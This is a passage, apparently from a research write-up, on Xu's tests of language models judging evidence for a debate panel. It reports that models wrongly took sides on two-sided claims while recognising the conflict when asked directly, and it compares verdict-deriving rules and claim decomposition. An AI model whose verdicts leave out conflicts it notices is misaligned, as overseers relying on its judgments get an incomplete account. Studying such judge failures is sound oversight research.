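Xu then asked the models, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence was materially two-sided. Two of them gave answers reliable enough to analyze, and each labeled the evidence two-sided for about two-thirds of the claims on which it had wrongly taken a side. These models could often identify the conflict when asked directly, even though their verdicts didn't reflect it.

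For a debate panel, this means the conclusion-based rule can give different results depending on whether the designer asks each judge for a verdict or derives it from the judge's rulings on the subclaims. Deriving the verdict might catch faults that judges like Xu's notice but leave out of their verdicts, but it might also introduce new errors. When Xu had the models break each claim into parts before ruling, three of the four corrected some of their one-sided errors, but only about half. The strongest model improved mostly by reporting conflicts even where all the evidence was on one side.
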